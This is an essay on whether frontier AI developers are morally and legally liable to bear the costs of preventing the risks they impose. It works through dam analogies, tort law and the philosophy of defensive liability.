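# Liability of AI Developers to Bear the Costs of Preventing the Risks They Impose

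## The argument and the ideas it uses

Liability for prevention costs concerns who should pay to stop a danger before it does any harm. In private life, most people would say that the person who wrongly created the danger should pay, and has little to complain about if others insist. In artificial intelligence, the question is about frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable available, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Critics accuse them of exposing the public to risks ranging from large-scale computer crime to human extinction. The costs of reducing those risks include safeguards and outside audits, as well as the delay and lost revenue from a slower release.

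The subject belongs partly to the philosophy of self-defense and partly to accident law. It also matters to donors, because a donor who can get a wrongdoer to pay for prevention may not have to pay for it herself. The argument that connects these things has five steps:

1. Frontier developers impose a serious risk on other people, and they do so wrongfully.
2. Whoever wrongfully imposes a risk is morally liable to bear the cost of preventing it, up to some limit.
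3. Lawful means exist to make developers bear that cost.
4. So a bystander's own money buys more prevention against this risk than against an equally bad natural one, where there is no one to charge.
5. So comparisons between AI safety and aid to very poor people should change, in favor of AI safety.

In this argument, a bystander is a person or organization, such as a donor or a campaign group, that neither creates the risk nor has any special responsibility to prevent it.

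### A flood and a dam

Suppose a village of 400 people lies beside a river. Heavy rain could drown many of them, but a $1 million embankment would remove the danger. Nobody caused the rain. A charity that wants the villagers safe, and can find no one else to pay, would have to pay the $1 million itself.

In another case, the same village faces the same chance of the same deaths, but the danger comes from a private dam upstream. The owner has skipped maintenance for years to save money and has ignored an engineer's warnings. Repairs cost $1 million. The charity could pay for them, or it could spend $50,000 on an expert report and a lawyer to persuade a court or a dam inspector to order the owner to do the work. If that succeeds, the $1 million that would have protected one village from the rain could protect twenty from neglected dams.

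The invented numbers favor the argument. Suing raises total spending from $1 million to $1.05 million and lowers only the charity's share. The lawsuit might also fail. If it has an even chance of success, and the charity pays for the repairs itself after losing, its expected cost is $550,000. If the chance of success is below one in twenty, the charity would expect to spend less by repairing the dam without suing.

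The flood case also slightly favors the argument because it leaves out any government. If there were one, the charity could spend its $50,000 lobbying for an embankment, and taxpayers would cover the $1 million, though they did nothing wrong. The charity's money goes further whenever someone else can be made to pay, whether or not that person is a wrongdoer. So the argument also needs the claim that a wrongdoer is easier to charge than the general public, or that charging a wrongdoer is less of a moral loss. The idea of moral liability is meant to support the second claim.

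### Moral liability and legal liability

A person is morally liable to a cost when others can impose it on her without wronging her. The dam owner is liable in this sense, so a court can send him the repair bill without anyone owing him compensation. Now suppose the dam begins to give way, and the only way to shore it up is to take an excavator from a nearby contractor who did nothing to cause the danger. Taking it may well be right, because it would save lives, but the contractor still has a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls this a lesser-evil justification, which requires the good achieved to exceed the harm by a wide margin and, most people think, gives the person harmed a claim to compensation. A liable person has no such claim, and typically may not fight back either.

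Philosophers developed the concept of defensive harm for cases of violence. They use it to mean whatever one imposes on a person to stop a threat for which that person is answerable, and their examples include grenades and poisoned arrows. The paper also applies the term to financial costs, an extension that needs some argument. Philosophers disagree about whether blame, responsibility or mere causation makes someone liable.

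Legal liability is being answerable in law, for example having to pay damages or obey an order. A person can have it without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case of a farmer who learned that his hayrick might catch fire. His attempt to make it safer made it worse, and the fire burned his neighbor's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because the test was what a reasonable person would have done. If only blame can make someone morally liable, the farmer was legally but not morally liable. Moral liability without legal liability matters more for AI. A company might risk millions of lives and so be morally liable for the cost of stopping, but if no statute forbids taking that risk and no one has been injured so far, there may be nobody whose claim a court would hear.

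The hayrick rule comes from tort law, the part of private law under which people sue those who have wronged them. In English-speaking countries, judges made most of it, case by case. The injured person brings the case, not the state as in a criminal trial, and has to show only that each element of the wrong is more likely than not. Most cases settle before trial. Someone who wins usually gets damages, a sum of money, though in a limited range of cases the court instead issues an injunction, an order to stop. The most common claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even after taking all due care.

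None of this requires a special AI statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that AI developers, like everyone else, already owe reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness while norms about careful AI development are still forming.

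Tort law also treats the two villages differently. It contains no general duty to rescue, so no court would make the dam owner build an embankment against the rain, even if it would cost him very little. This is hard to explain for economists who see tort as a system of safety incentives, because the loss is the same whether rain or the owner's neglect causes the flood. Legal philosophers who see tort as settling what one person has done to another can explain it easily, because the owner has done nothing to the people beside the river if rain floods their village.

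### How large a bill, and who else pays it

Narrow proportionality limits how much a liable person may have to bear, given the harm averted. In the encyclopedia's entry on self-defense, Angela is about to slap Victoria over tomato juice spilled on a carpet, and Victoria's only defense is a flamethrower. Although Angela is in the wrong, Victoria has to take the slap. A cost of a million dollars to protect 400 people seems well within this limit.

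Wide proportionality limits the harm that may fall on people who are not liable. If the repairs require draining the reservoir, and farms that depend on it lose a harvest, the farmers' losses need a much stronger justification than the owner's. Costs that a court imposes on the owner can also be shifted to others later. Suppose the owner sells water to the village and raises his prices until he has recovered half the repair bill. The villagers have then paid for half of the repairs that protect them. The share of an imposed cost that ends up on customers, workers or others is called the pass-through, and here it is 50 percent.

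Necessity is the condition that no less harmful means would avert the threat equally well. If a $100,000 spillway would make the village just as safe, nobody may insist on the million-dollar repair. But a cheap measure that will probably fail does not rule out an expensive one that will probably work.

Culpability is how blameworthy someone is for a threat once any excuses are taken into account. An owner who ignored warnings is more culpable than one whose inspector forged the safety reports, and some philosophers think the more culpable owner should bear more of the cost of preventing the threat.

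The charity is in no danger itself and acts to defend the villagers, which philosophers call other-defense. On one common view, if the owner has lost his right not to bear the cost, anyone in a suitable position may impose it on him.

The most important idea for donors is the liability discount, which is the reduced weight, if any, given to costs that fall on people liable to bear them. Consider a man who can escape a murderous attacker either by pushing him off a ledge, which breaks the attacker's leg, or by jumping, which breaks his own arm. A broken leg is worse than a broken arm, yet most people would let him push. One explanation is that the attacker's injury counts for less. Oliver (2018) builds on this idea in *Liability and Culpability*. He argues that we should treat liability as a reason to give less weight to the liable person's interests when deciding what to do, rather than simply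 as the loss of a right. Liability can then be included in a calculation, which is what a donor comparing causes would need. This leaves open how large the discount should be, and a discount that fits the attacker's case may not apply to a company's financial costs.

### How the steps can fail

Steps 1 and 2 are moral claims, though step 1 also depends on facts about how dangerous the models are. Step 3 is about institutions. Economists would describe it as getting companies to internalize their costs, which means bearing the costs of their activity instead of leaving them to others. A company that had to pay for every accident it caused would keep spending on precautions as long as each extra dollar prevented more than a dollar of expected damage.

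That incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Such a defendant is called judgment-proof, and the threat of paying does not deter it. An article in Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no single firm could cover a catastrophe on that scale. Remedies that work before the harm occurs are therefore important. One is abatement, in which a court orders the defendant to remove a continuing danger or pay for its removal. The order against the dam owner would be an abatement order.

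Step 4 is arithmetic, given the costs and probabilities. Step 5 requires further arithmetic about what aid achieves, and a moral judgment about how much the developers' costs should count.

The steps can fail separately. If the dam owner has moved his money abroad, step 3 fails, though he is just as morally liable. If the lawsuit costs $2 million, step 4 fails, however good the courts are. Even if steps 1 to 4 are true and a dam village is cheaper to protect than a flood village, malaria nets for a third village could be more cost-effective than protecting either, and then the donor should buy the nets.

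Step 4 also does not depend on step 2. A charity that found a legal trick for making an innocent neighbor repair the dam would have the same small bill. The owner's moral liability distinguishes the dam case from merely shifting costs onto someone else. If the owner's million dollars counts in full, protecting the dam village costs $1.05 million, slightly more than protecting the flood village, and the charity's apparent saving comes only from leaving out the owner's costs. If the owner's million counts for nothing, the cost is $50,000. Most of the difference between those figures depends on the liability discount, so a donor who rejects the discount has much less reason to find the dam case persuasive.

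### Who has argued for it

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument about AI, though most of its parts are in print. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues for something like step 1. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He compares this with the choice to release a new frontier model, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström concludes that the companies' risk-taking is unacceptable, but he admits that requiring consent from every person would give each of them a veto over any large project, so he settles for democratic consent.

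Nate Soares comes closer to the full argument with his idea of "apocalypse insurance". In the discussion of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he describes risking other people's property without the means to cover the loss as "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". Since extinction would leave no one to collect, he thinks the companies would have to pay the endangered public in advance. One commenter estimated that AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year, assuming a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 and valuing the world at twenty years of its output. Soares replied that he was defending a principle and had no particular policy in mind. Unlike a charge for prevention, his premium compensates people for bearing the risk, and it makes them safer only if it is high enough to deter the companies.

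Some lawyers support step 3. Weil, replying to van der Merwe and his co-authors, argues that liability deserves more than the supporting role they give it because it directly addresses the central problem, that developers do not bear the risks they create. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that when a smaller accident reveals that a system is dangerous, the developer should also pay for the risk of a catastrophe that no insurer could cover. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, hints at step 4 in telling Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". On this view, spending a small amount on litigation changes how a much larger company behaves.

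Step 5 has the least support. Rethink Priorities, a research group, has compared aid with work on existential risk under contractualism, roughly the view that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. The group found that contractualism was more favorable to helping the global poor, and found no requirement to put injustices ahead of the needs of badly-off strangers. A defender of the five steps can accept that last finding, because the dam village has no greater claim on the charity than the flood village. It is only cheaper to help, if the owner can be made to pay and his money counts for less.

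## What makes a person liable to bear the cost of stopping a threat

It was easy to hold the dam owner liable because he had skipped the maintenance and ignored a warning. Suppose instead that he had maintained the dam as well as any engineer could ask, and it cracked anyway because of a flaw deep in the concrete. His dam would still put the village in the same danger. Philosophers disagree about whether he would be liable for the repairs, and their answers matter for any company that takes every reasonable precaution and still endangers people.

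Philosophers mostly use a case called Conscientious Driver to debate what makes a person liable. A woman who maintains her car well and always drives carefully sets out for the cinema. By bad luck, her car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who will die unless he throws a grenade that destroys the car and kills her. In a contrasting case, a reckless driver has drunk most of a bottle of whisky and knows he can barely steer, but drives anyway to avoid paying for a taxi. His car heads for the same pedestrian.

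Almost everybody would let the pedestrian throw the grenade at the reckless driver, and many would let him throw it at the careful one. But a driver is liable only if throwing the grenade would not wrong her, so permission to throw it is weaker evidence of liability than it seems. Tadros points out in *Causation, Culpability and Liability* that the careful driver might keep her right to life while the pedestrian's right to protect himself overrides it. He would then wrong her even though he was permitted to throw the grenade.

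An act can be wrong relative to the agent's evidence or relative to the facts. The careful driver's trip was permissible relative to her evidence, since she had no reason to expect trouble. It was wrong relative to the facts, because nobody who knew what was about to happen could justify going to the cinema. The reckless driver's trip was wrong in both senses.

### Responsibility for a risk that goes wrong

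McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that the careful driver is liable. On his account, people are liable when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and have no objective justification for what they are doing. Harm is unjust if its victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. The driver chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for her own purposes and knew that driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Now either she or the pedestrian has to die, and McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to bear the harm than to impose it on him.

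McMahan sees self-defense as the counterpart of accident law. Courts distribute harm after an accident by ordering compensation, and self-defense distributes it beforehand. His rule is stricter than the law's, because it holds even a careful driver liable, while the law would not make that driver pay damages for injuring a pedestrian. He thinks liability increases with culpability, so a reckless driver is liable to more harm.

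McMahan admits that the moral difference between the careful driver and the pedestrian is slight, since the pedestrian could have stayed at home. The difference determines who should die only because they cannot share a death. If each could escape with an injury, he thinks the pedestrian might have to accept his share instead of killing the driver. People can divide prevention costs in any proportion, so by McMahan's reasoning the careful dam owner might owe only part of a repair bill that the negligent one would owe in full.

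Seth Lazar doubts that there is even a slight difference between the driver and the pedestrian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the pedestrian could foresee that walking beside a road might put him in the way of a runaway car, so perhaps the two should toss a coin. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers by moving the accident to a poor village where cars hardly ever appear. The driver there still runs a small risk of hitting somebody, but no villager takes a noticeable risk by going for a walk. This seems a good answer for villages, but it is weaker for towns, where most pedestrians also drive.

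Bazargan agrees with McMahan that the careful driver is liable, but not that she is liable to be killed. He proposes that someone who bears a given percentage of the moral responsibility for a threatened harm is liable to at most that percentage of the harm. If a blameless company bore 10 percent of the responsibility for a threat of $1 million in damage, it would be liable for at most $100,000. Bazargan thinks the pedestrian may still kill the driver, because killing someone who is liable to a good deal of harm is a lesser evil than letting her kill someone who is liable to none.

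In McMahan's hardest case, a villain has rigged a man's cell phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb next to you, and the man is about to make an ordinary call. McMahan says the man is not liable because phone calls are not the kind of activity that endangers other people, so he could not have foreseen the threat. A rigged phone is much less likely than a car accident, but it is possible. If the two cases differ only in probability, then a small change in probability decides whether someone keeps his right to life.

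Ambulance drivers are also a difficult case for McMahan. Most people hesitate to call an ambulance driver liable when her vehicle goes out of control, since others want her to take the risk. But he can find no principled place to draw a line between her and someone taking a sick dog to the vet or going to a philosophy talk about liability.

### Blame

The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan thinks liability requires blame. *Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) counts people as liable if they set out to kill purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, without justification or excuse, and the defender has to kill them to survive. It also counts people who knowingly and without excuse lead a defender to believe that they are doing this, which would cover a prankster with a realistic toy gun. The careful driver does not meet these conditions, but the reckless driver does if he knew he might kill someone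 and drove anyway.

In one of her examples, which is close to the subject of risk, a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He has done something terrible whether or not the gun would fire. McMahan observes in *Self-Defense and Culpability* that we tend to think the defender is justified in killing him even if the defender's belief turns out to be false.

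It is harder to say whether negligence makes a person liable. A driver who should have noticed that his brakes were failing, but never thought about them, is careless without knowingly taking a risk. Ferzan does not count him as liable, a view Tadros finds very hard to believe. Tadros agrees that negligence is not enough to make people liable to be killed, but thinks it may still make them liable to something less. He seems clearly right if they only have to pay a repair bill.

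The hardest case for Ferzan is one in which the attacker makes a reasonable mistake. A murderer has escaped from prison, and a frightened homeowner opens the door to find the murderer's identical twin, an innocent man whose car has broken down. The homeowner attacks him with a knife. Nobody could blame the homeowner, yet most people think the twin may kill him in self-defense. Some would say the homeowner gambled and lost. Ferzan replies that the homeowner would also have been gambling with his own life if he had done nothing. Bazargan thinks this reply misses the difference between risking your own life and risking someone else's to protect it.

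Bazargan also compares liability for the costs of prevention with liability for compensation. An injured hiker who is losing blood breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and uses the bandages he finds there. He does nothing wrong, yet by ordinary standards he owes the owner for the window and the bandages. So people can owe compensation without being to blame, and Bazargan can find no good reason to require blame for bearing the costs of prevention if compensation does not require it. The analogy with the careful driver is imperfect, though, because the hiker knowingly used up someone else's property, while the driver only imposed a risk.

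### Acting as if someone had no right

Jonathan Quong agrees with Ferzan about the careful driver and with McMahan about the homeowner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong holds that people are liable if they are responsible for a threat and treat the victim as if he lacked a right he has. The homeowner does this, because his attack would be permissible only if the twin had lost his right to life, and the twin had not.

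The careful driver does not act as if the pedestrian lacked rights. Careful driving does enough good to justify its risks, so Quong thinks nobody has a right that other people refrain from it. She can therefore drive to the cinema while respecting every right the pedestrian has. This argument does not apply to the reckless driver. The benefits of drunk driving could not justify it as a general practice, so the pedestrian has a right against it, and the reckless driver acts as if the pedestrian had no such right.

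Quong calls this the moral status account, and David Clark argues that it exempts too many people from liability. Someone might dynamite a building in the mistaken belief that it is empty. He is wrong about whether anyone is in danger, but his views about rights may be sound. Someone else might wrongly believe that the good he will do outweighs the harm. He accepts that his victims have rights but thinks the benefits override them. Clark thinks that both kinds of mistake can make people liable. The second kind is a bigger problem for Quong if his account is meant to cover risky industries, because the people who run them usually defend the risks by pointing to the benefits.

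### An enforceable duty

Victor Tadros thinks that all these accounts are too simple. In his view, a person is liable to bear a cost whenever she has a duty to bear it and others may enforce that duty, because someone with the standing to enforce it can then make her bear the cost without wronging her.

Liability, then, need not involve a threat. Tadros, in *Duty and Liability*, gives the example of British taxpayers who had to pay 50 percent on earnings above £150,000. If the tax was just, they were liable to it, though they had not given up any right by earning the money. He also thinks that a passer-by who could save a drowning child but would lose a finger doing so has a duty to save the child, and that others may throw him into the pond if he refuses.

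Causing a threat, even without fault, makes a person's duty to help stop it more demanding. Tadros imagines someone who gives money for twenty years to a charity that turns out, to everyone's surprise, to be a front for a gang planning murders. He thinks the donor has a stronger duty to help stop the murders than a stranger has, and that someone who drew a salary from the charity may have a stronger one still. Similarly, Tadros concludes that the careful driver is liable to some harm but not to death, and that any further harm the pedestrian does to her needs a lesser-evil justification. Culpability adds to liability, so the reckless driver has to bear more.

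This account is most controversial when applied to innocent bystanders. Suppose a hit man is about to shoot Dan, and the only person Dan can force to stop him is Irene, a bystander who would suffer a minor injury. Tadros says that Irene is liable to that injury because she has an enforceable duty to rescue Dan at a small cost to herself. He expects libertarians to disagree. If he is right, the taxpayers who might fund an embankment against the flood are also liable to bear some of its cost, and they differ from the dam owner only in how much they are liable to bear.

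Oliver accepts that duties and liabilities tend to go together but doubts that one explains the other. He compares them to two effects of a common cause. In his view, a culpable choice is often the underlying reason a person has both a duty to stop the threat and a liability to bear the cost of stopping it. This is an objection to Tadros's explanation more than to his verdicts, since we could still estimate someone's liability by asking what she has a duty to do.

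### Why the careful driver matters more when the cost is money

All four philosophers can agree that the reckless driver is liable. McMahan and Tadros think the careful driver is liable too, while Ferzan and Quong think she is not. This disagreement may make little practical difference to the pedestrian, because Quong also thinks he may kill her. Quong's reason is that people may give their own lives extra weight, even against someone who is not liable.

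But that kind of permission belongs to the pedestrian and perhaps to those who love him. A stranger who threw the grenade on his behalf could not appeal to that permission, and neither could a charity or a court. To make someone bear the cost of prevention, a third party usually has to show either that she is liable or that the benefit is much larger than the cost to her. So a careful risk-imposer has a better defense against strangers than against her victims.

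McMahan and Tadros disagree less when the cost is money. They differ over whether the careful driver is liable to be killed, but both could hold her liable to a lesser cost.

### Burri on permissible risks

In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri (2020) questions whether people become liable by taking a permissible risk they could foresee. She criticizes accounts like McMahan's, but starts by trying to repair them.

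It is hard to define "foreseeable" in the way McMahan needs. Suppose a man flips his light switch at nine every evening, and tonight, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, doing so will cause a flash that kills his neighbor. McMahan needs to say that the driver could foresee the danger and that this man could not. But neither could foresee it if a foreseeable harm is one that would not surprise them, and both could if it is one they could conceive of. A numerical threshold does not help much. Suppose an activity counts as risky when an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone. An experienced owner walking a gentle dog has no idea whether his walk exceeds that threshold, and the answer changes with the group of dog walkers we compare him to.

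Burri's solution is to look at duties of care. An activity is foreseeably risky if, like driving and unlike flipping a switch, people may do it only when they take certain precautions. On this view, people are responsible for a threat only if it comes from a danger those precautions are meant to prevent. If the noise of your engine gives a heart patient on his porch a heart attack, you are not responsible, because the duties of careful driving are not meant to prevent that. People are also not responsible for dangers that nobody could yet have known about.

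So McMahan can distinguish the driver from the man at the switch. Burri asks why this distinction should make the driver liable. Defenders of McMahan's account often appeal to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of bad luck, but not because of their own choices. Ronald Dworkin distinguished "option luck", such as losing money on a stock you chose to buy, from "brute luck", such as being hit by a meteorite. The driver took a gamble and lost, so it seems fair that she should bear the loss.

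Burri thinks this moves too fast. Perhaps the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, while the pedestrian enjoys walking and does not need a car. Then she never had a reasonable alternative to the gamble. Or perhaps everyone in town drives about equally often. Then the pedestrian has made the same choices as the driver, and only chance separates them. A town could also adopt a rule that careful drivers pay for the harms they threaten, or a rule that those harms stay where they fall. As long as everyone knows the rule and has fair options under it, luck egalitarians have no reason to prefer either. Burri concludes that responsibility for a permissible risk supports liability only if:

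1. people have substantially equal opportunities;
2. they could reasonably have avoided the risky activity;
3. everyone knows that those who take such risks have to absorb the harms they threaten;
4. there are independent moral reasons for making them do so;
5. the risks are not reciprocal, as they would be if everyone imposed them on everyone else.

She thinks these conditions do not generally hold in the real world, and that blame is a better basis for liability. Blameworthy people have, by definition, done something they could have known they ought not to do, so they have little reason to complain about bearing the cost, however unjust their society is.

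This is a strong argument against deriving the careful driver's liability from her choice alone. It is less useful to someone who has taken an impermissible risk, because Burri then counts any permissible alternative as reasonable, even one that would have left the person much worse off. Lost profits would therefore be no defense. Her argument is also compatible with charging careful people under a publicly known rule that society has other good reasons to adopt. She mentions the economists' reason, that people who have to bear the costs their activity imposes on others will do about the right amount of it.

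### Strict liability and the victim's rights

The most recent work in this debate is in tort theory and concerns whether careful people should pay for the harm they do. *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk* (Steel, 2025) discusses a book by Gregory Keating, who defends strict liability in some cases. Keating thinks that certain rights depend only on the facts. If I take your umbrella, reasonably believing it is mine, I have still violated your right to it. Other rights, on his view, depend partly on the evidence. For example, I violate your right against accidental injury only if I failed to take reasonable care.

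Steel asks why our bodies should have less protection against accidents than our property has against innocent mistakes. If the pedestrian has a right not to be injured, whatever the driver knew or intended, then a careful driver who hits him violates that right however well she drives. Steel considers the objection that such a right would paralyze everyone, because any action might accidentally hurt somebody. He answers that liability could cover only known or foreseeable risks that people take for their own benefit. He adds that a bad effect on behavior is a reason for the law to grant some people immunity, but doesn't show that their victims had no right. If he is correct, Quong's defense of the careful driver is doubtful, because it uses the benefits of driving to show that the pedestrian has no right against it.

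Steel also suggests a better way to handle ambulances. Keating holds that people who benefit from harming others should compensate them, as when a shipowner damages someone's dock in an emergency to save a more valuable ship. Steel points out that the shipowner should pay even if the ship sinks anyway. He suggests that liability depends on whose interests made the damage permissible. Someone driving to the cinema may impose risks because of her own interests, while an ambulance driver may do so because of the patient's. Steel is more confident of this view for deliberate damage than for risk, but he doubts that driving is so ordinary that its risks need no such justification. He even thinks that if very safe self-driving cars became cheap, choosing to drive oneself might be enough to justify strict liability.

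Steel uses an example to connect compensation to prevention. Suppose I attack you because of a reasonable mistake, and you can protect yourself only by throwing my chest of £10,000 at me. If you may do that, Steel asks why you may not take the £10,000 to repair the injury if I injure you first. The example works well for mistaken attackers, whom Quong also holds liable. It is less persuasive about the careful driver, because anyone who thinks that the pedestrian has only a personal permission to defend himself can deny that the driver owes him anything.

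### What one would have to find out about a risk-imposer

To show that the dam owner was liable on Ferzan's view, an investigator would need evidence of what he actually knew, such as the engineer's letter and proof that he had read it. For McMahan, it would be enough that dams are a known danger and that the owner chose to run one. Tadros could hold the owner liable to bear some cost even if nobody had suspected that dams were dangerous.

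She would also need to know how careful he had been. On Ferzan's view, an owner who had done everything he should would owe nothing, and on McMahan's he would owe less. On Quong's view, she would have to ask whether running dams of this kind, with the usual precautions, does enough good to justify the risk to people downstream. If it does not, even a very careful owner might be liable.

Suppose the owner's bank had threatened to ruin him unless he cut costs. On Ferzan's account, he would not be liable if this fully excused him, and McMahan would let a partial excuse reduce what he owes. Quong disagrees about partial excuses. He imagines two muggers who threaten identical attacks, one of them partially excused by mild pressure from other people, and finds it hard to believe that this mugger's victim is permitted less force. He thinks the importance of the threatened right determines how much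 force the victim may use.

Finally, the investigator would have to establish the owner's causal role, which is harder when other people's choices come between a risk-imposer and the harm. McMahan argues that an official who supplies the legal arguments for a torture policy can be liable for the torture, even though someone else carries it out. But a murderer's mother is not liable for the murder, although it would not have happened without her. He does not say exactly which causal connections count.

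It is also unclear how much a small contribution matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who holds a woman down in a bathtub while 110 helpers, paid $20 each, pour in a liter of water apiece. A hundred liters are enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference to whether she dies. It still seems that she may kill at least one of them if she has to do so to save herself.

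## From stopping an attacker to charging for prevention

Philosophers test their accounts of liability on cases involving grenades, knives and bathtubs, whereas a company that endangers the public would have to pay money. Compensation is a good first link between these cases, since almost everyone accepts that a person who wrongly damages someone's property has to pay for it. If the same principles apply to repairing a harm and to preventing it, then someone who would owe compensation after a disaster can also owe money beforehand to help prevent it.

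### Paying before and paying after

Karhu argues in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate* that a person is liable to a given cost of compensation exactly when, before the injury, she was liable to have the same cost imposed on her to prevent it. He calls this the substantive symmetry of compensation and self-defense.

His first argument is that any mismatch between what a victim may impose on an attacker in defense and what she may later claim in compensation would have strange results for victims. If she could impose more in defense, someone too disabled to fight back would have less protection than someone who could, although the attacker did the same thing to both. If she could claim more afterwards, she might have to let the attacker hurt her and then collect a sum that costs him more than her defense would have, and she would even have a reason to let him.

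Karhu's second argument is about why attackers are liable at all. He thinks people have a duty not to push too much of the cost of their choices onto others who haven't consented. An attacker can breach this duty by carrying out his threat, or by carrying it out and then refusing to pay, and it is hard to see why the limit on what he owes would differ between the two cases. Quong denies that liability is about sharing costs fairly, and has suggested that defense and compensation may follow quite different rules.

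The third argument does not depend on any theory of why attackers are liable. Defense usually prevents an injury, while compensation usually makes up for it with something else, and Karhu suspects that this difference misleads people into thinking that timing matters. He imagines that I have already lost my left leg and you are about to cut off my right one. In four versions of the story, I can do one of the following, always at the same cost to you:

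1. stop you before you strike;
2. reattach my right leg afterwards;
3. regrow my left leg before you strike, though I cannot stop you;
4. regrow my left leg afterwards.

The first two save my right leg, and the last two replace it. Within each pair only the timing differs, and Karhu cannot believe that timing alone changes how much you have to bear. He then argues that the limit on what you must bear cannot be lower for replacing a leg than for saving it, because a wrongdoer should not owe less when the best remedy is unavailable.

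Karhu also gives a simpler example, much like Bazargan's injured hiker. A backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty mountain cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive, so he owes the owner for the furniture. Karhu then supposes that hikers on this mountain always carry credit cards, and that the owner has fitted the door with a card machine that charges them for the damage as they enter. If the owner will be entitled to the money anyway, it hardly seems to matter whether he collects it before or after the damage.

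McMahan used the same cabin as a counterexample. The owner may claim compensation afterwards, but he may not defend his furniture by keeping the backpacker out, so liability to compensation does not seem to imply liability to defence. Karhu replies that this compares unequal burdens, since keeping the backpacker out would kill him, while compensation would only take from him the price of some furniture. The defensive equivalent of compensation is charging him for the furniture before he enters. This seems right, and it implies that a person can be liable to pay for damage that nobody may forcibly stop him from doing.

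Steel's *Defensive and Remedial Liability* defends a looser claim, that the same or very similar considerations make people liable to defensive measures and to the enforcement of private-law remedies. He does not extend the claim to punishment. Some private-law remedies are already defensive, such as the right to cut off a neighbor's overhanging branches. Others respond to a past wrong but cover the cost of preventing further harm. If someone shoots you in the leg and you will probably develop arthritis without expensive treatment, the damages will include the cost of the treatment.

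Steel considers several objections to treating defense and compensation alike. One is that defense prevents harm while compensation cures it. He compares two poisonings, each with a 75 percent chance of killing you. In one, you have already received the poison and can reach the antidote only by breaking the poisoner's arm. In the other, there is no antidote, but you can break his arm before he injects you. Your reason for breaking his arm seems much the same in both cases.

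Another objection is that nobody has done anything wrong until the harm occurs. Steel answers that risking harm without justification can already be a wrong. He also doubts that it matters much whether a further wrong has been completed. Suppose you have culpably rolled two boulders down a hill. One has injured somebody, and the other is about to hit somebody else. You could save either person, but you would die doing it. Steel sees no reason to favor the person already hit. He thinks the main difference is in the evidence, because before the harm we have only a probability.

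The objection that the cost of compensation can be spread is harder to dismiss. If I injure your leg and a replacement costs £10,000, a penny from each of a million people would cover it without really hurting anybody, so why should I pay it all? Steel replies that your claim against me does not depend on what other people could have organized. If a lifeguard could form a human chain to save a drowning man but refuses, the man may still save himself at the expense of whoever put him in danger. This is a good answer for victims but a less complete one for a government, which can spread the cost itself and would need some further reason to charge the wrongdoer instead of taxpayers. If the wrongdoer is culpable, that may be reason enough.

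If Karhu or Steel is right, Bazargan's objection to Ferzan is also stronger. The objection is that if compensation does not require blame, prevention should not either. Steel points out in *Culpability and Compensation* that people can owe compensation under English private law without being morally to blame.

### Charging for a catastrophe that may never come

Karhu says that charging before harm and charging after it differ only in timing "provided the threat is already engaged and certain to occur". A dam that has started to give way meets this condition, but a dangerous AI model may not. It might cause a catastrophe, or it might run for years and be retired without hurting anyone.

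Suppose, in the card machine case, that only one sheltering hiker in ten burns the furniture, doing $1,000 of damage, and the machine cannot identify which hikers will do it. If it charged everyone the full amount, the owner would collect $10,000 for every $1,000 he lost. Charging everyone $100 would cover his losses exactly, but nine hikers in ten would be paying for damage they never did. Those hikers could object that they would have owed nothing afterwards, so by Karhu's own symmetry they owe nothing now. Steel's poison cases do involve a probability, but it is a 75 percent chance of death, which is far higher than 1 in 10,000.

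The philosopher Helen Frowe offers one answer to the nine hikers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among those who think fairness requires people to bear the costs of their own risky activities. On what she calls the internalization model, bearing these costs is part of what makes the activities permissible. A pedestrian may have no right that other people stay home instead of driving to the cinema, but she can still have a right that they not make her bear the cost of their driving. If a man's brakes fail and he is about to crash through a neighbor's fence, the neighbor may damage his car to save the fence, or let him hit it and send him the bill. He has to bear the cost either way, even if he was not at fault.

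Frowe argues against Quong's defense of the careful driver, which rested on the benefits of driving in general. She thinks someone driving to see a film cannot justify the risk by pointing to ambulances and deliveries, which his trip does nothing to help. If a horse rider or a hunter imposes the same tiny risk for the same amount of fun, all three activities are equally acceptable. They are acceptable because life would be very restricted if nobody could take such risks, and because the people taking them are willing to bear the costs.

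Quong objects that many victims cannot defend themselves, so liability to defensive force does not reliably move costs back to the people who create them. Frowe answers that defense and compensation can work together, with victims using whichever is available. This is plausible for cars but does not help much with a catastrophe that people cannot fend off and no company could pay for. A company that creates such a risk therefore seems to lack permission for it on Frowe's model. She writes about willingness to pay, and a company could be sincerely willing but unable to pay, but willingness alone would not protect victims. She does allow people to pool their liabilities in a mutual insurance scheme.

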